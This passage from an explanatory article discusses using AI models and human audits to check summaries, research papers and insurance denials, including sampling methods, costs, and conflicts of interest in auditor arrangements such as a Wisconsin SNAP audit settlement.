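If the same model writes a summary and checks it, the check may add little. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times, and the repeats found no further errors. Pooling models from three companies raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 91. Among the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, two of the best caught the same citation and numerical errors hardly more often than chance would predict. A checker from a different company therefore seems worth having.

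Using a checker from a different company won't solve the problem of omissions. Fox and colleagues repeated part of their test with a second company's model, which did somewhat better but had the same weakness. What the checker reads may matter more than which company built it. Two unrelated models will both miss the nurse's note if they work only from a one-page summary that leaves it out.

Researchers or AI tools planted the errors in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a model is especially likely to overlook its own mistakes.

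### Who pays, who chooses the auditor and who sees the result?

AI checking is cheap. In Litvak's test, the best model cost about 30 cents a paper, or four cents for each planted error it caught. A specialist service, Refine.ink, cost about $50 a paper but found some errors that the general-purpose models missed. Having people decide cases again costs much more. If a doctor charges $150 an hour and needs 40 minutes per file, an audit of 483 files costs about $48,000.

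An insurer could run an AI check on every denial and use a small random audit to estimate what share of wrong denials the AI catches. The audit has to include denials the AI passed, because the insurer can't estimate that share from flagged cases alone. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 of 10,000 denials. Doctors re-decide 200 of the flagged denials and find half of them wrong, which suggests 500 wrong denials in that group. They also re-decide 300 of the 9,000 that the AI passed and find nine wrong, or 3%, which suggests another 270. The AI would then have caught about 500 of 770 wrong denials, or 65%. Because the second estimate rests on only nine errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

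An auditor with a stake in the result can distort it. Wisconsin's health services department agreed to pay nearly $7 million to resolve alleged false claims over its SNAP audits. The Justice Department says Wisconsin admitted using a consultant to review the error cases its own auditors found, and Virginia admitted hiring the same firm. Agri-Pulse reports that the consultant's pay in Wisconsin depended on the state winning a federal performance bonus. Congress has since abolished the bonuses, but the new penalties give states a similar motive.

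Rechecking only the cases marked as wrong can lower the measured error rate but never raise it. If auditors find 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a consultant successfully disputes 30 of them, the rate falls from 10% to 7%, even if the auditors overlooked 30 other errors. A fair recheck would also include some of the cases the auditors passed.

Independent auditors have less reason to overlook problems. In New York, the state comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations of the hiring law that the city's enforcers had missed. The health department's inspector general chose which denials to examine and published the method, the margins of error and a description of each denial that the reviewers faulted. A company that pays for its own audit could come closer to this standard by letting an outsider draw the sample and committing in advance to publish the result.

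Planted errors need some secrecy. Litvak released the altered papers and the full list of errors so that others could build on the method, accepting that this made the set useless for future tests. An institution could keep its planted cases private and still publish how many it used, how many its reviewers caught and how many correct cases they flagged. None of the insurers, employers or arbitration providers described so far appears to publish those numbers.
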